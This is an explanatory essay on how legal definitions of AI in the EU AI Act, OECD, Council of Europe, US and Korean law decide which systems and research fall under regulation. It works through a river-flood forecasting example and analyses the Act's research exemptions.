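# How the legal definition of AI shapes which research escapes regulation

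## What does a legal definition decide, and how can research fall outside it?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, treaties and export controls, each of which must state its scope, meaning the things, people and activities it applies to. Most AI laws set their scope by applying to "AI systems" and defining that term. Anyone whose work fits the definition may have to test it, document it or report on it to an authority. Work outside the definition is exempt from these duties, even if it is dangerous, although other laws, such as those on privacy or product safety, still apply to it.

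Drafting such a clause has proved hard. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* compares a hundred laws, strategies and international agreements from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. About a third contained no definition at all. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording so broad that, read literally, it would count a sundial or a dollar-store calculator as AI. These counts probably overstate the legal problem, because few judges would apply a statute that literally, and many of the texts without a definition are declarations and national strategies, which impose no duties. But some of the texts without a definition are binding laws.

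### Three ways to forecast a flood

Suppose a laboratory builds three models to forecast how high a river will rise after heavy rain. Each model is a mathematical procedure that turns inputs (rainfall, soil moisture) into an output (the river's level tomorrow). Legal definitions of AI have to distinguish between models like these.

One consists of fixed equations. Engineers write down the physics of water moving through a channel and take the channel's slope, width and roughness from surveys and handbooks. Another is a regression, a formula such as

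level = *a* + *b* × rainfall + *c* × soil moisture,

in which a computer picks the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that would have given the smallest errors on past floods. The remaining model is a neural network. It passes the inputs through layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection, called a weight, affects the result. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. That adjustment is training. A modest network might have a million weights, and nobody sets any of them by hand.

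The boundaries between the three are blurred. Hydrologists often adjust the roughness of a channel until their equations reproduce past floods, which brings fixed equations close to regression. The arithmetic that produces the regression's three numbers is the same whether a statistician calls them "estimated" or a programmer calls them "learned".

Laws measure the computing used in training by the total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each example. If the laboratory runs 100,000 river records through its million-weight network a hundred times, the total is 6 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup>, or 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP. Fitting the regression takes perhaps a million FLOP. The fixed equations need no training, though running them for a large river basin can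 still require a big computer.

A model is also only one part of the product a person uses. In the Safety Report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, filters and other software. The distinction affects who has legal duties, because rules on models apply to developers, while rules on systems can apply to the organisations that deploy them.

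### What a good definition has to do

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists the requirements that a legal definition should meet. Schuett derives most of them from principles that already bind lawmakers in the EU and the United States. He later revised the paper to cover the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act.

A legal definition must not be over-inclusive, which means it must not cover cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate. In the EU, this would violate the principle of proportionality. It must also not be under-inclusive and omit cases that the purpose does reach, because the law would then be ineffective. It must be precise enough to determine whether a particular case falls under it, and people without expert knowledge must be able to understand it, at least in principle. Both requirements are based on the EU principle of legal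 certainty and the American doctrine against statutes whose meaning ordinary people have to guess. The definition should also be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have. Schuett adds that it should be flexible enough to remain applicable as technology changes.

He then measured existing definitions of "AI" against the list, and they clearly passed only on flexibility. A phrase such as "able to achieve goals" covers a program that plays board games, which needs no regulation, but leaves out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goal. Definitions that refer to human intelligence use a term whose meaning is disputed. Schuett calls understandability and practicability debatable. The words seem familiar, but no court could run a Turing test (a conversation in which a questioner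 tries to tell machine from human) for every case. He admits that the scoring is subjective.

Schuett argues that "AI" is among the vaguer terms a statute could use, and that although courts routinely interpret vague words, leaving the problem to judges does not remove it. The Commission's draft nevertheless used a single definition of AI. Schuett explains this by calling the term an "empty shell", since annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses largely determined what the draft regulated. That explanation applies less well to the final Act, which has no list of techniques. Its definition depends instead on whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs, and so does more to determine what is regulated than the one Schuett dismissed.

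He proposes instead that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and name its causes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the boundary should be drawn where risk-based duties apply, regardless of what people informally call AI.

### Five places to draw the line

Schuett sorts the causes of risk into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Existing laws also set their scope by the resources used to make a model and by naming particular items, which gives five kinds of criteria in all.

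A definition based on technique names a method, such as supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answers. Developers know which method they used, so the definition is precise and easy to apply. But it also covers harmless programs that use the method and misses dangerous ones that don't. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) reports a concern that if the EU definition excludes automation by hand-written rules, it leaves out scoring systems that help decide eligibility, whatever harm they do. Simple statistical methods such as regression are an awkward case. The Commission's 2021 draft included them, and *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) says that two analyses of the draft found its definition too broad.

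Definitions based on function or capability classify a system by what it does or could do. They remain useful when methods change. How much they cover depends on how demanding the wording is, since "makes predictions" covers nearly all scientific software and "can perform a wide range of tasks" covers very little of it. Even a clear capability can group unlike things. Schuett points out that an industrial robot and a vending machine both manipulate their physical surroundings. A developer also may not know what a new model can do until someone has tested it.

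A law that defines AI by use applies when somebody puts a system to a named purpose, such as hiring or policing. Of Schuett's three categories, only this one avoids over-inclusion, because the purpose is often the source of the risk. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm.

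An input-based threshold measures what went into the model, usually training computation and sometimes data. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows the model's abilities. But the figure is only a proxy for risk. The Safety Report describes distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one and gains much of its ability with relatively little computation. A threshold on training computation also doesn't count computation used to run a physical simulation, because that isn't training.

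Finally, an authority can list items by name or specification, such as a type of chip, or designate a particular model. This avoids arguments over whether a listed item is covered, but new items aren't covered until the authority adds them.

The table shows how an invented rule of each kind applies to the flood models. It includes two rules for function and capability because their wording matters so much.

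| Rule | Fixed equations | Regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique: "software built by machine learning" | Outside | Disputed | Covered |
| Function: "software that makes predictions" | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Capability: "models able to perform a wide range of tasks" | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Use: "software with which a public authority issues flood warnings" | Covered once an authority uses it | Covered once an authority uses it | Covered once an authority uses it |
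| Input: "models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP" | Outside | Outside | Outside, by a factor of more than 100 billion |
| Listed item: a named type of AI chip | Outside | Outside | Model outside; the chip it trains on may be covered |

Legislators have mostly defined AI in words rather than numbers. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined define general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) or a type of it. Fifteen of those rely on a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a numerical threshold and a power to designate models. For most developers, whether the definition covers a model therefore depends on how someone interprets its wording.

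A rule that draws its line by technique or by input is process-based, meaning that it depends on how a thing was made. A product-based rule depends on what the finished thing is or does. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015), a short essay by an American law professor, illustrates the difference with crops. The EU strictly regulates crops altered with recombinant DNA techniques, while crops altered by radiation or chemicals face almost no regulation, even though those treatments change a plant's genes at random. Similarly, the technique rule in the flood table separates three models that may issue identical forecasts, while the function rule treats them alike.

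Schuett would combine several elements in one definition, as in a regulation that applies to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". As he argues, this makes a law more precise and less over-inclusive. But a system has to meet every element to be covered, so each added element creates another way to fall outside the law, a drawback he says little about.

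### Four ways out

Research can fall outside a law because it does not meet the definition, is exempt, or stays under a threshold, or because the event that triggers the law's duties never happens. All four are possible under the EU Act's terms as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes them.

The fixed flood equations probably fail the definition, since people wrote every rule in them. The neural network meets it, but the Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The Act's threshold concerns general-purpose models. If one is trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk and adds duties. Providers of general-purpose models below that figure still have the ordinary duties, so falling below a threshold may reduce a provider's duties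 without removing them all. The Act is triggered when a provider places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there, or when someone uses its output in the EU. A laboratory that trains its network, compares the forecasts with old floods and publishes a paper may never trigger it.

These ways of escaping regulation differ in how long they last. Suppose a flood agency adopts the laboratory's network. The research exemption ends and the triggering event occurs, even though the code hasn't changed, so any duties that apply to flood warning now apply to the network. If the agency adopts the fixed equations instead, they remain outside the definition. The definition's wording matters so much because only a model that falls outside it continues to escape regulation after leaving the laboratory.

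### Relabelling, redesign and work nobody meant to cover

Much of the work outside AI law was never close to being covered by it. Engineers wrote equations for rivers long before any legislature considered AI, and those who still do so aren't avoiding regulation. Researchers can avoid a rule in two ways. They can relabel their work, describing it in terms that place it outside the rule without changing it, or redesign the work itself so that it falls outside.

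Relabelling is a form of what financial lawyers call regulatory arbitrage, which *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes as exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Yew and colleagues cite Japan's whaling, which killed about 330 whales a year for "research" under an exemption for science. A standard example of redesign is Chrysler's PT Cruiser. According to the law blog post *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), the company gave the car a footprint that let it count as a "light truck" under American environmental rules.

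Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some systems into line with the EU AI Act can cost up to €400,000, while fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. Companies therefore have a financial reason to find legal ways to stay outside the Act. Writing in 2025, however, Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act and argued mostly from episodes in other fields.

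Whether a legal definition is based on technique or purpose affects which forms of avoidance can work. If the laboratory renames its neural network a "hydrological statistics tool", a rule about technique should still cover it, because an inspector can examine how the model was built. A rule about purpose is easier to avoid by renaming, since much of the evidence about purpose comes from the laboratory's own account. Redesign is harder for regulators to counter, because a rule about neural networks no longer applies if the laboratory replaces its network with a regression. The public may then gain a model that is easier to check or lose a better forecast.

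Burk thinks lawmakers should sometimes welcome this. Under patent law, competitors are expected to "invent around" a patent, but swapping one known substitute for another counts as infringement. He suggests a similar test to separate real innovation from "costly formal opportunism", though he concedes that it will be hard to predict where such innovation will occur and whether it will do any good. AI poses a further difficulty because the laboratory that gave up its network and another that only ever used regression may end up with identical models, which a definition based only on the model has to treat the same.

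## Which systems count as AI in current laws and treaties?

The EU AI Act takes its scope from the definition of "AI system" in Article 3, a sentence of about fifty words. The European Commission, the EU's executive, divides that sentence into seven elements in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

| Element | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | Required, but all software qualifies |
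| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Required, at a very low level |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Required, but nobody need have stated them |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Required, and the main test |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Required; the list gives examples |
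| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Required, but data in another program is enough |

Most of the required elements exclude very little. For autonomy, for example, the Commission rules out only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program counts as autonomous if someone types in the inputs and it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The flood regression passes this test, and a spreadsheet arguably does too. The law firm Linklaters objects in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* that most programs run by themselves once written, and gives Microsoft Word as an example.

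Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while in use. Under the Act, an AI system "may" be adaptive but doesn't have to be, so a neural network whose weights never change after training can still qualify. Objectives are the goals of the computation, such as minimizing the average error on past floods. The Act distinguishes these from the system's intended purpose, such as warning a town about floods. The intended purpose often determines whether the provider has any duties.

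The remaining criterion is inference. Engineers usually use the word for running a finished model on new inputs, but Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, extends it to the capability to derive models or algorithms from data. The Commission accordingly reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring to the phase in which developers build the system. The test therefore depends largely on how a system was built, which is why the flood network meets it and the fixed equations probably don't.

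A system can also meet the test without learning from data. The recital mentions "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", and the Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis. Such a program might have one rule linking fever and a stiff neck to suspected meningitis, and another linking suspected meningitis to a laboratory test. Its engine chains the rules and recommends the laboratory test, although nobody wrote a rule leading directly from the symptoms to that test. Yet the same recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and doctors supplied all the rules here. The distinction seems to depend on whether the program works out a route through the rules or follows one that its developers laid down. Linklaters complains that the Commission gives little help with this, since all computer programs use logic.

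### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission's draft of April 2021 used a list of techniques in an annex rather than an inference test. It covered software developed with any of these techniques, provided the software could produce outputs such as predictions for objectives that humans had defined. The annex had three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising probabilities as evidence arrives), search and optimisation.

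That last group covered much ordinary software, since a route planner uses search and a spreadsheet can fit a regression. In a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2022), Mikołaj Barczentewicz warned that the proposal could become a law governing all software. By then the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, was considering a compromise that required a system to be capable of "learning, reasoning or modelling". Barczentewicz considered both definitions too broad.

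Others feared the effects of a narrower definition. In AlgorithmWatch's *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope*, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now warned that companies might switch from machine learning to expert systems if only machine learning counted as AI. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, argued for a broad definition in a March 2022 *Wired* essay, which the school summarised in *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*.

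Bryson argued for a broad definition of AI. The draft's heavy duties applied only to listed hazardous uses, such as deciding who receives a loan or a public service, so a broad definition would barely affect computer games and vacuum cleaners. She argued that a narrow definition would reward bad engineering. A company could escape oversight by switching to hand-written rules while still making the same decisions. Or it could choose the most obscure architecture available, enjoy the prestige of "real" AI, and leave inspectors unable to tell what the system was doing. Under a broad definition, neither choice would change the company's legal position, so it might as well use the simplest method that works. She proposed defining intelligence as computing an appropriate action from context.

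Her best evidence concerns conventional software, with no machine learning. Fujitsu wrote an accounting system for the British Post Office that contained bugs, and the courts trusted its figures over the workers who ran the branches. Some of those workers went to prison. But if the law should cover ordinary accounting software, her reasoning supports regulating consequential software in general, and the word "AI" adds little. Her approach also depends heavily on the list of hazardous uses, because a use that legislators forget stays unregulated however broad the definition is.

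In December 2022 the Council proposed to keep machine learning and logic-based methods in the definition and drop statistical methods. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 named no techniques and resembled the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that had first defined AI systems in 2019. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, near the end of the EU negotiations, and the legislators' compromise in the final Act followed that revision closely. Recital 12 lists legal certainty and international convergence among the reasons.

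The first two groups in the list of techniques moved from the annex to the recital, where they help courts interpret "infers". The statistical group is gone, although the Commission's guidelines now mention "search and optimisation methods" as examples of logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

### What the Commission's guidelines leave out

The Commission released a first version of its guidelines in February 2025, just after the definition began to apply. Two months later, Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted that the Commission had approved the text but not formally adopted it. The adopted version, numbered C(2025) 5053, is dated 29 July 2025.

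On hardware the Commission is generous. "Machine" includes quantum computers, and it includes "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". A developer therefore can't leave the definition simply by abandoning silicon. The limits lie in the software, where the guidelines place four groups of systems outside the definition:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a model that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can share out its bandwidth. This group also takes in some physics-based simulation.
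- Basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or drawing a chart of sales by region.
- Classical heuristics, meaning hand-written rules of thumb for finding a good solution quickly. The example is a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores each position by fixed rules.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Few people would want to regulate a sales chart. The trouble begins with the first group, which mentions linear and logistic regression. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event. To estimate the chance that a river will overflow, a computer might fit

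*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* = *a* + *b* × rainfall + *c* × soil moisture.

As in the earlier regression, *a*, *b* and *c* come from data. Suppose past floods give *a* = −6, *b* = 0.08 per millimetre of rain and *c* = 5, with soil moisture measured from 0 to 1. With 50 mm of rain and a moisture of 0.4, *z* is 0 and the probability is 50 per cent. With 75 mm and the same moisture, *z* is 2 and the probability rises to 88 per cent.

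It is unclear whether the Commission meant to exclude such a model. Its guidelines exclude systems that "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read strictly, this covers only a program that speeds up the fitting of a regression. But the Commission then concedes that "those models" can infer, and excludes them anyway because, it says, they do not go beyond basic data processing. Most readers will take this to mean that regression models themselves are excluded.

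If so, the reasoning is hard to reconcile with the recital, under which inference takes a system beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. The Commission describes basic data processing as involving no learning at any stage, but a regression learns its coefficients. The guidelines also give a spam filter trained on labelled e-mails as a standard example of AI, and logistic regression is a textbook way to build one. There is also no clear technical border between regression and neural networks, since a network with one unit that uses the formula above to turn its weighted inputs into an output is a logistic regression.

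For hard cases, the Commission suggests that a system's use "in consolidated manner for many years" could indicate that it does only basic data processing. Regression is certainly old, since Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805. But banks have used neural networks to detect card fraud since the early 1990s, and the guidelines list fraud detection as AI. They also list the expert systems of the 1970s. Age evidently can't settle whether a system counts as AI, and the guidelines give no number of years and no reason why a familiar method should be safer. Applied strictly, the indicator would let systems drop out of the law as they aged, however much harm they did. Linklaters calls it "hardly a principled basis" for a definition. Bryson reports that a lawyer from Google favoured a similar idea on a panel in 2020, which was to regulate only AI based on new machine-learning algorithms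 less than two years old.

Two of the other groups also have problems. The guidelines exclude simple prediction systems from the definition because of their performance, if a basic statistical rule could perform as well. On a literal reading, this would also exclude a large neural network that forecasts no better than a simple average. The chess program works by searching through possible moves, but the Commission lists search as an AI technique a few paragraphs earlier.

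The Commission's position is partly defensible. Recital 12 requires it to exclude "simpler traditional software", and no technical boundary exists for it to adopt. It also phrases the indicator cautiously and warns against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines omit a better argument for excluding regression, which is that the legislators deleted "statistical approaches" from the draft, presumably for a reason. But that argument is limited because they kept machine learning, which includes regression.

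### Courts and the 2026 amendment

Companies that rely on an exclusion take a risk, because the guidelines bind nobody outside the Commission. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also promised to update the guidelines in light of experience in its announcement, *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025).

The Court has had few chances to consider the definition. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote that, to his knowledge, two references from a district court in Sofia were the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. One of them, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), concerns automatically generated mobile phone bills. It contains seventeen questions, most of them about consumer law and the right to an explanation.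 None is about the definition of an AI system, although billing software that applies a tariff would be a good test of the exclusion for human-written rules.

The other case comes closer. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes an insurance dispute in which a court expert used software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The Sofia court asks whether such a program is a high-risk AI system. The program must be an AI system to qualify, and the word "or" in the question leaves open whether it is. The judges could address that point or decide the case without it. EU Law Radar lists the case as pending.

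The European Union left the definition of AI unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026 to make compliance easier. In Article 3, the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the meaning of "safety component" and added two definitions of company size. An AI system that serves as a safety component can fall into the high-risk category. A system used only for convenience or efficiency no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Narrowing a risk category while keeping the broad definition of AI is much what Bryson had recommended.

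### Definitions outside the EU

The OECD's revised definition and the EU's both centre on a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU moved both traits into the definition itself, so lawyers have to ask whether each is a condition. The OECD's text is a recommendation to governments and creates no duties for developers.

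The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, uses the same wording. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the definition from the OECD to help harmonise terminology between countries. The report also contrasts AI with simpler software that follows human-written rules, in nearly the same words as the EU's recital.

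The convention won't enter into force until it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed twenty-one signatories, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified the convention in May 2026. It declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty is unlikely to bring many new systems under regulation in the EU.

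One of the two definitions of AI in American federal law comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401, which borrowed from the OECD's 2019 definition. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". It adds that these systems perceive environments, turn their perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. The OECD later dropped the reference to human-defined objectives and added "content" to the outputs, which suits chatbots and image generators better, but the American statute kept the older wording. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the statute's definition, as did President Trump's January 2025 order changing course.

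Section 238(g) of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 gives five descriptions of AI, and meeting any one is enough. One covers systems that learn from experience or that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight. Another covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning. A third covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", such as cognitive architectures and neural networks. The other two cover systems that act rationally, such as software agents, and sets of techniques that approximate a cognitive task.

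That limb depends on what the designer was imitating, so a system can meet it without inferring anything. ELIZA, a program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in a script, would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether the flood network does. It is a neural network, which the limb names, but nobody designed it to act like a human. (It qualifies anyway, because it learns from data.)

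Section 238(g) mainly affects federal agencies, and the White House budget office had to write guidance on how to apply it. Its memorandum M-24-10, issued in 2024 and replaced in 2025, excluded systems whose behaviour depends only on human-defined rules, which would exclude ELIZA. But the office also told agencies that no system was too simple to qualify, whatever the type of model or the amount of training data. Under that instruction, regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics, counts as AI. European officials reached the opposite conclusion about regression, although both definitions aim to separate AI from ordinary automation.

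California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer how to generate outputs. The word "engineered" has no counterpart in the EU definition and could matter for systems that people build but wouldn't call machines. Otherwise the definition has little effect on what the law regulates, because the law's duties fall on developers of "frontier models", which must be adaptable to a wide range of tasks and trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

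South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, first defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding language. It then defines an AI system as an AI-based system that infers outputs such as predictions and decisions. The second definition resembles the OECD's in requiring inference, but the first relies on the comparison with human intelligence that Schuett criticised as vague. One could argue that the flood regression qualifies because it "learns", or that it does not because estimating three numbers is not a human intellectual ability. The word "electronic" is also narrower than the Commission's reading of "machine".

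The table shows how each definition applies to the flood models. Except for the exclusion, which comes from the Commission's guidelines, the entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording that courts could reject.

| Law or text | Fixed equations | Regression | Neural network | What follows for a covered system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably outside | Disputed; guidelines appear to exclude it | Covered | Depends mostly on use |
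| OECD definition | Probably outside | Probably covered | Covered | Nothing binding |
| Council of Europe convention | Probably outside | Probably covered | Covered | Nothing until it enters into force; then governments must act |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Probably outside | Probably covered | Covered | Mainly federal research policy |
| Section 238(g) | Arguable, if they run without oversight | Covered | Covered | Mainly rules for federal agencies |
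| California SB 53 | Probably outside | Probably an "AI model" | An "AI model" | Nothing below the frontier threshold |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably outside | Disputed | Covered | Depends on use, type of output or computing |

The neural network is covered in every row, and in most of them its developer still has little or nothing to do.

### When the definition matters

The European Commission expects that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the EU AI Act. The Act's main duties apply to prohibited practices, high-risk uses and a few situations that require transparency, such as when people are talking to a machine and must be told so. General-purpose models have separate rules, and most research is exempt before it reaches the market.

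Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of AI systems whatever the risk. The 2026 amendment softened it, so they must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. For a firm that uses a regression to forecast sales, falling under the Act's definition of AI may mean little more in practice than some staff training.

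Linklaters concludes that the definition may not matter much in practice, because the heavily regulated uses generally need sophisticated technology that will clearly be AI, and elsewhere the question is "largely academic". This is probably right for facial recognition or chatbots, but it is less convincing for credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk. Lenders have long used logistic regression to estimate whether an applicant will repay. If the guidelines are right about regression, a bank that scores applicants this way avoids the high-risk duties that a competitor using a neural network must meet. The competitor could even switch to regression to avoid those duties, as Bryson predicted.

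Applicants would still have some protection under other laws. *SCHUFA*, a data protection case that EU Law Radar discusses, concerned a German credit agency that calculated a probability score and left the lending decision to a bank. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was already an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The ruling doesn't depend on whether the agency's formula counts as AI.

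## When is AI research exempt from the rules?

A system that meets the EU AI Act's definition of AI is still outside the Act if one of two research exemptions applies. *Article 2 Scope* gives their current wording, which the European Union did not change when it amended the Act in July 2026.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, including their output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone developed them and put them into service. This exemption applies even when a system is finished and in daily use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. This second exemption applies whatever the purpose of the work, and Recital 25 confirms that it covers companies developing products. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

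Neither clause exempts scientists' everyday tools. Under Recital 25, any other AI system that people use for research stays within the Act, so a commercial chatbot doesn't become exempt when a chemist asks it to summarise papers.

### The events that end an exemption

Placing on the market means supplying a system or a general-purpose model in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". The supply can be free. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use in the EU for its intended purpose, whether the user is someone else or the developer. A hospital that starts diagnosing patients with software it wrote itself has put that software into service without selling anything.

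Testing in real-world conditions is a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* that the Act defines this testing without defining "real-world conditions". Article 60 permits it for high-risk systems, subject to official approval, participants' informed consent, oversight and a time limit. Until July 2026, the article covered only the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring. The amendment extended it to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. For a system that isn't high-risk, losing the research exemption usually changes little.

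### A university model from laboratory to market

Suppose a university trains a neural network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Article 2(8) exempts the work while the researchers build the network and try it on stored images, even if they hope to sell it one day. If they then use the finished network to study thousands of old images, they have arguably put it into service for their own use. In that case the exemption depends on Article 2(6), which covers the network only if they developed it solely for science. Data protection law applies throughout.

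Next they test it on volunteers. If the volunteers come to the university's laboratory and the researchers only compare the network's answers with a dermatologist's, Article 2(8) probably still applies. If doctors in a clinic see the answers and treat patients accordingly, the test is taking place in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not cover. Article 2(6) is unlikely to apply either, because the tool is then used to treat patients as well as for research.

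"Silent mode" is an intermediate case, in which a neural network runs in the clinic but nobody there sees its output. Meszaros and colleagues think this may still count as real-world testing, because the network is doing the job its developers intended. Checking the cameras or the data link in the same clinic would not count as real-world testing.

The researchers then publish a paper and upload the network's weights for anyone to download. Machine learning conferences encourage this step, which is the one lawyers disagree about most. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that it may end both exemptions. The Article 2(8) exemption lasts only until a model reaches the market, and a free download can count as supply. Article 2(6) mentions putting into service but not placing on the market, so they read it as covering use inside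 a laboratory or by a direct collaborator, but not publication. Meszaros and colleagues read Article 2(6) more broadly and treat a system placed on the market solely for research as exempt. The wording supports Wernick and Meding, since the legislators wrote both phrases into Article 2(8) and only one into Article 2(6), but the recital's promise to respect freedom of science supports the broader reading.

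The university's best defence is that publishing a paper isn't a commercial activity, in which case it has placed nothing on the market. Under the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, whether supply is commercial depends on the circumstances, including how regular it is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists doesn't count as commercial. Wernick and Meding reply that non-profit bodies can act commercially, and that the Act envisages public authorities as providers. This shows that a university can be a provider, but not that every upload makes it one. One model attached to one paper looks like occasional supply. A laboratory that uses company funding to release a new version every few months is harder to classify.

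What researchers upload also matters. The high-risk duties apply to systems, so weights alone may escape them, but a web page where visitors can test their own photographs turns the model into a system. Wernick and Meding therefore advise researchers to publish only the model, state that it is for research and not for high-risk uses, and make users agree to this. Such notices have some legal effect under Article 25, because a provider that has clearly ruled out conversion into a high-risk system need not give its documentation to someone who converts it anyway. The advice works less well for general-purpose models, where the duties apply to the model itself. The Act's separate exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones.

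Both clauses exempt the research they cover from the whole Act, including its prohibitions, so Wernick and Meding go too far when they suggest that research on prohibited kinds of AI is never exempt.

A hospital now downloads the weights and builds them into a diagnostic tool. Neither exemption covers using the tool on patients. The hospital has put a system into service for its own use, so it is probably the provider, especially if the university had ruled out clinical use. The tool is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. But the July amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for such products to 2 August 2028. A system already lawfully in service by then generally does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly.

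When a hospital uses an AI tool only for research, whether the tool is exempt depends on what it was built for. According to Meszaros and colleagues, a tool built solely for science is exempt, but a commercial screening product that a university buys purely for research is not. They find no clear answer for a tool that its developers meant for patients and later confined to research. Read literally, Article 2(6) does not exempt it, even though its use is as harmless as that of an exempt tool.

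Finally, the university licenses the network to a company, which sells a diagnostic app under its own name. The app is not exempt, and the company has the provider's duties. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether the earlier research loses its exemption retroactively. Nothing in Recital 25 suggests that it does, since the recital requires compliance when the resulting system reaches the market. But the company will have to document the training data and design choices, which is difficult if the university kept no records. An early agreement with the company could also cast doubt on whether the network was developed for the "sole purpose" of research, and some public funders require academics to have a commercial partner from the start.

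### Long development and internal use

Wernick and Meding worry about academics whom the Act catches by accident, while others fear that companies will describe ordinary business as research. The exemption in Article 2(8) has no time limit, and a company can use a model extensively before releasing it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public.

Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act mostly covers AI systems that companies use internally. A company that gives its European staff an AI system is supplying it "for own use in the Union", which is part of the Act's definition of "putting into service".

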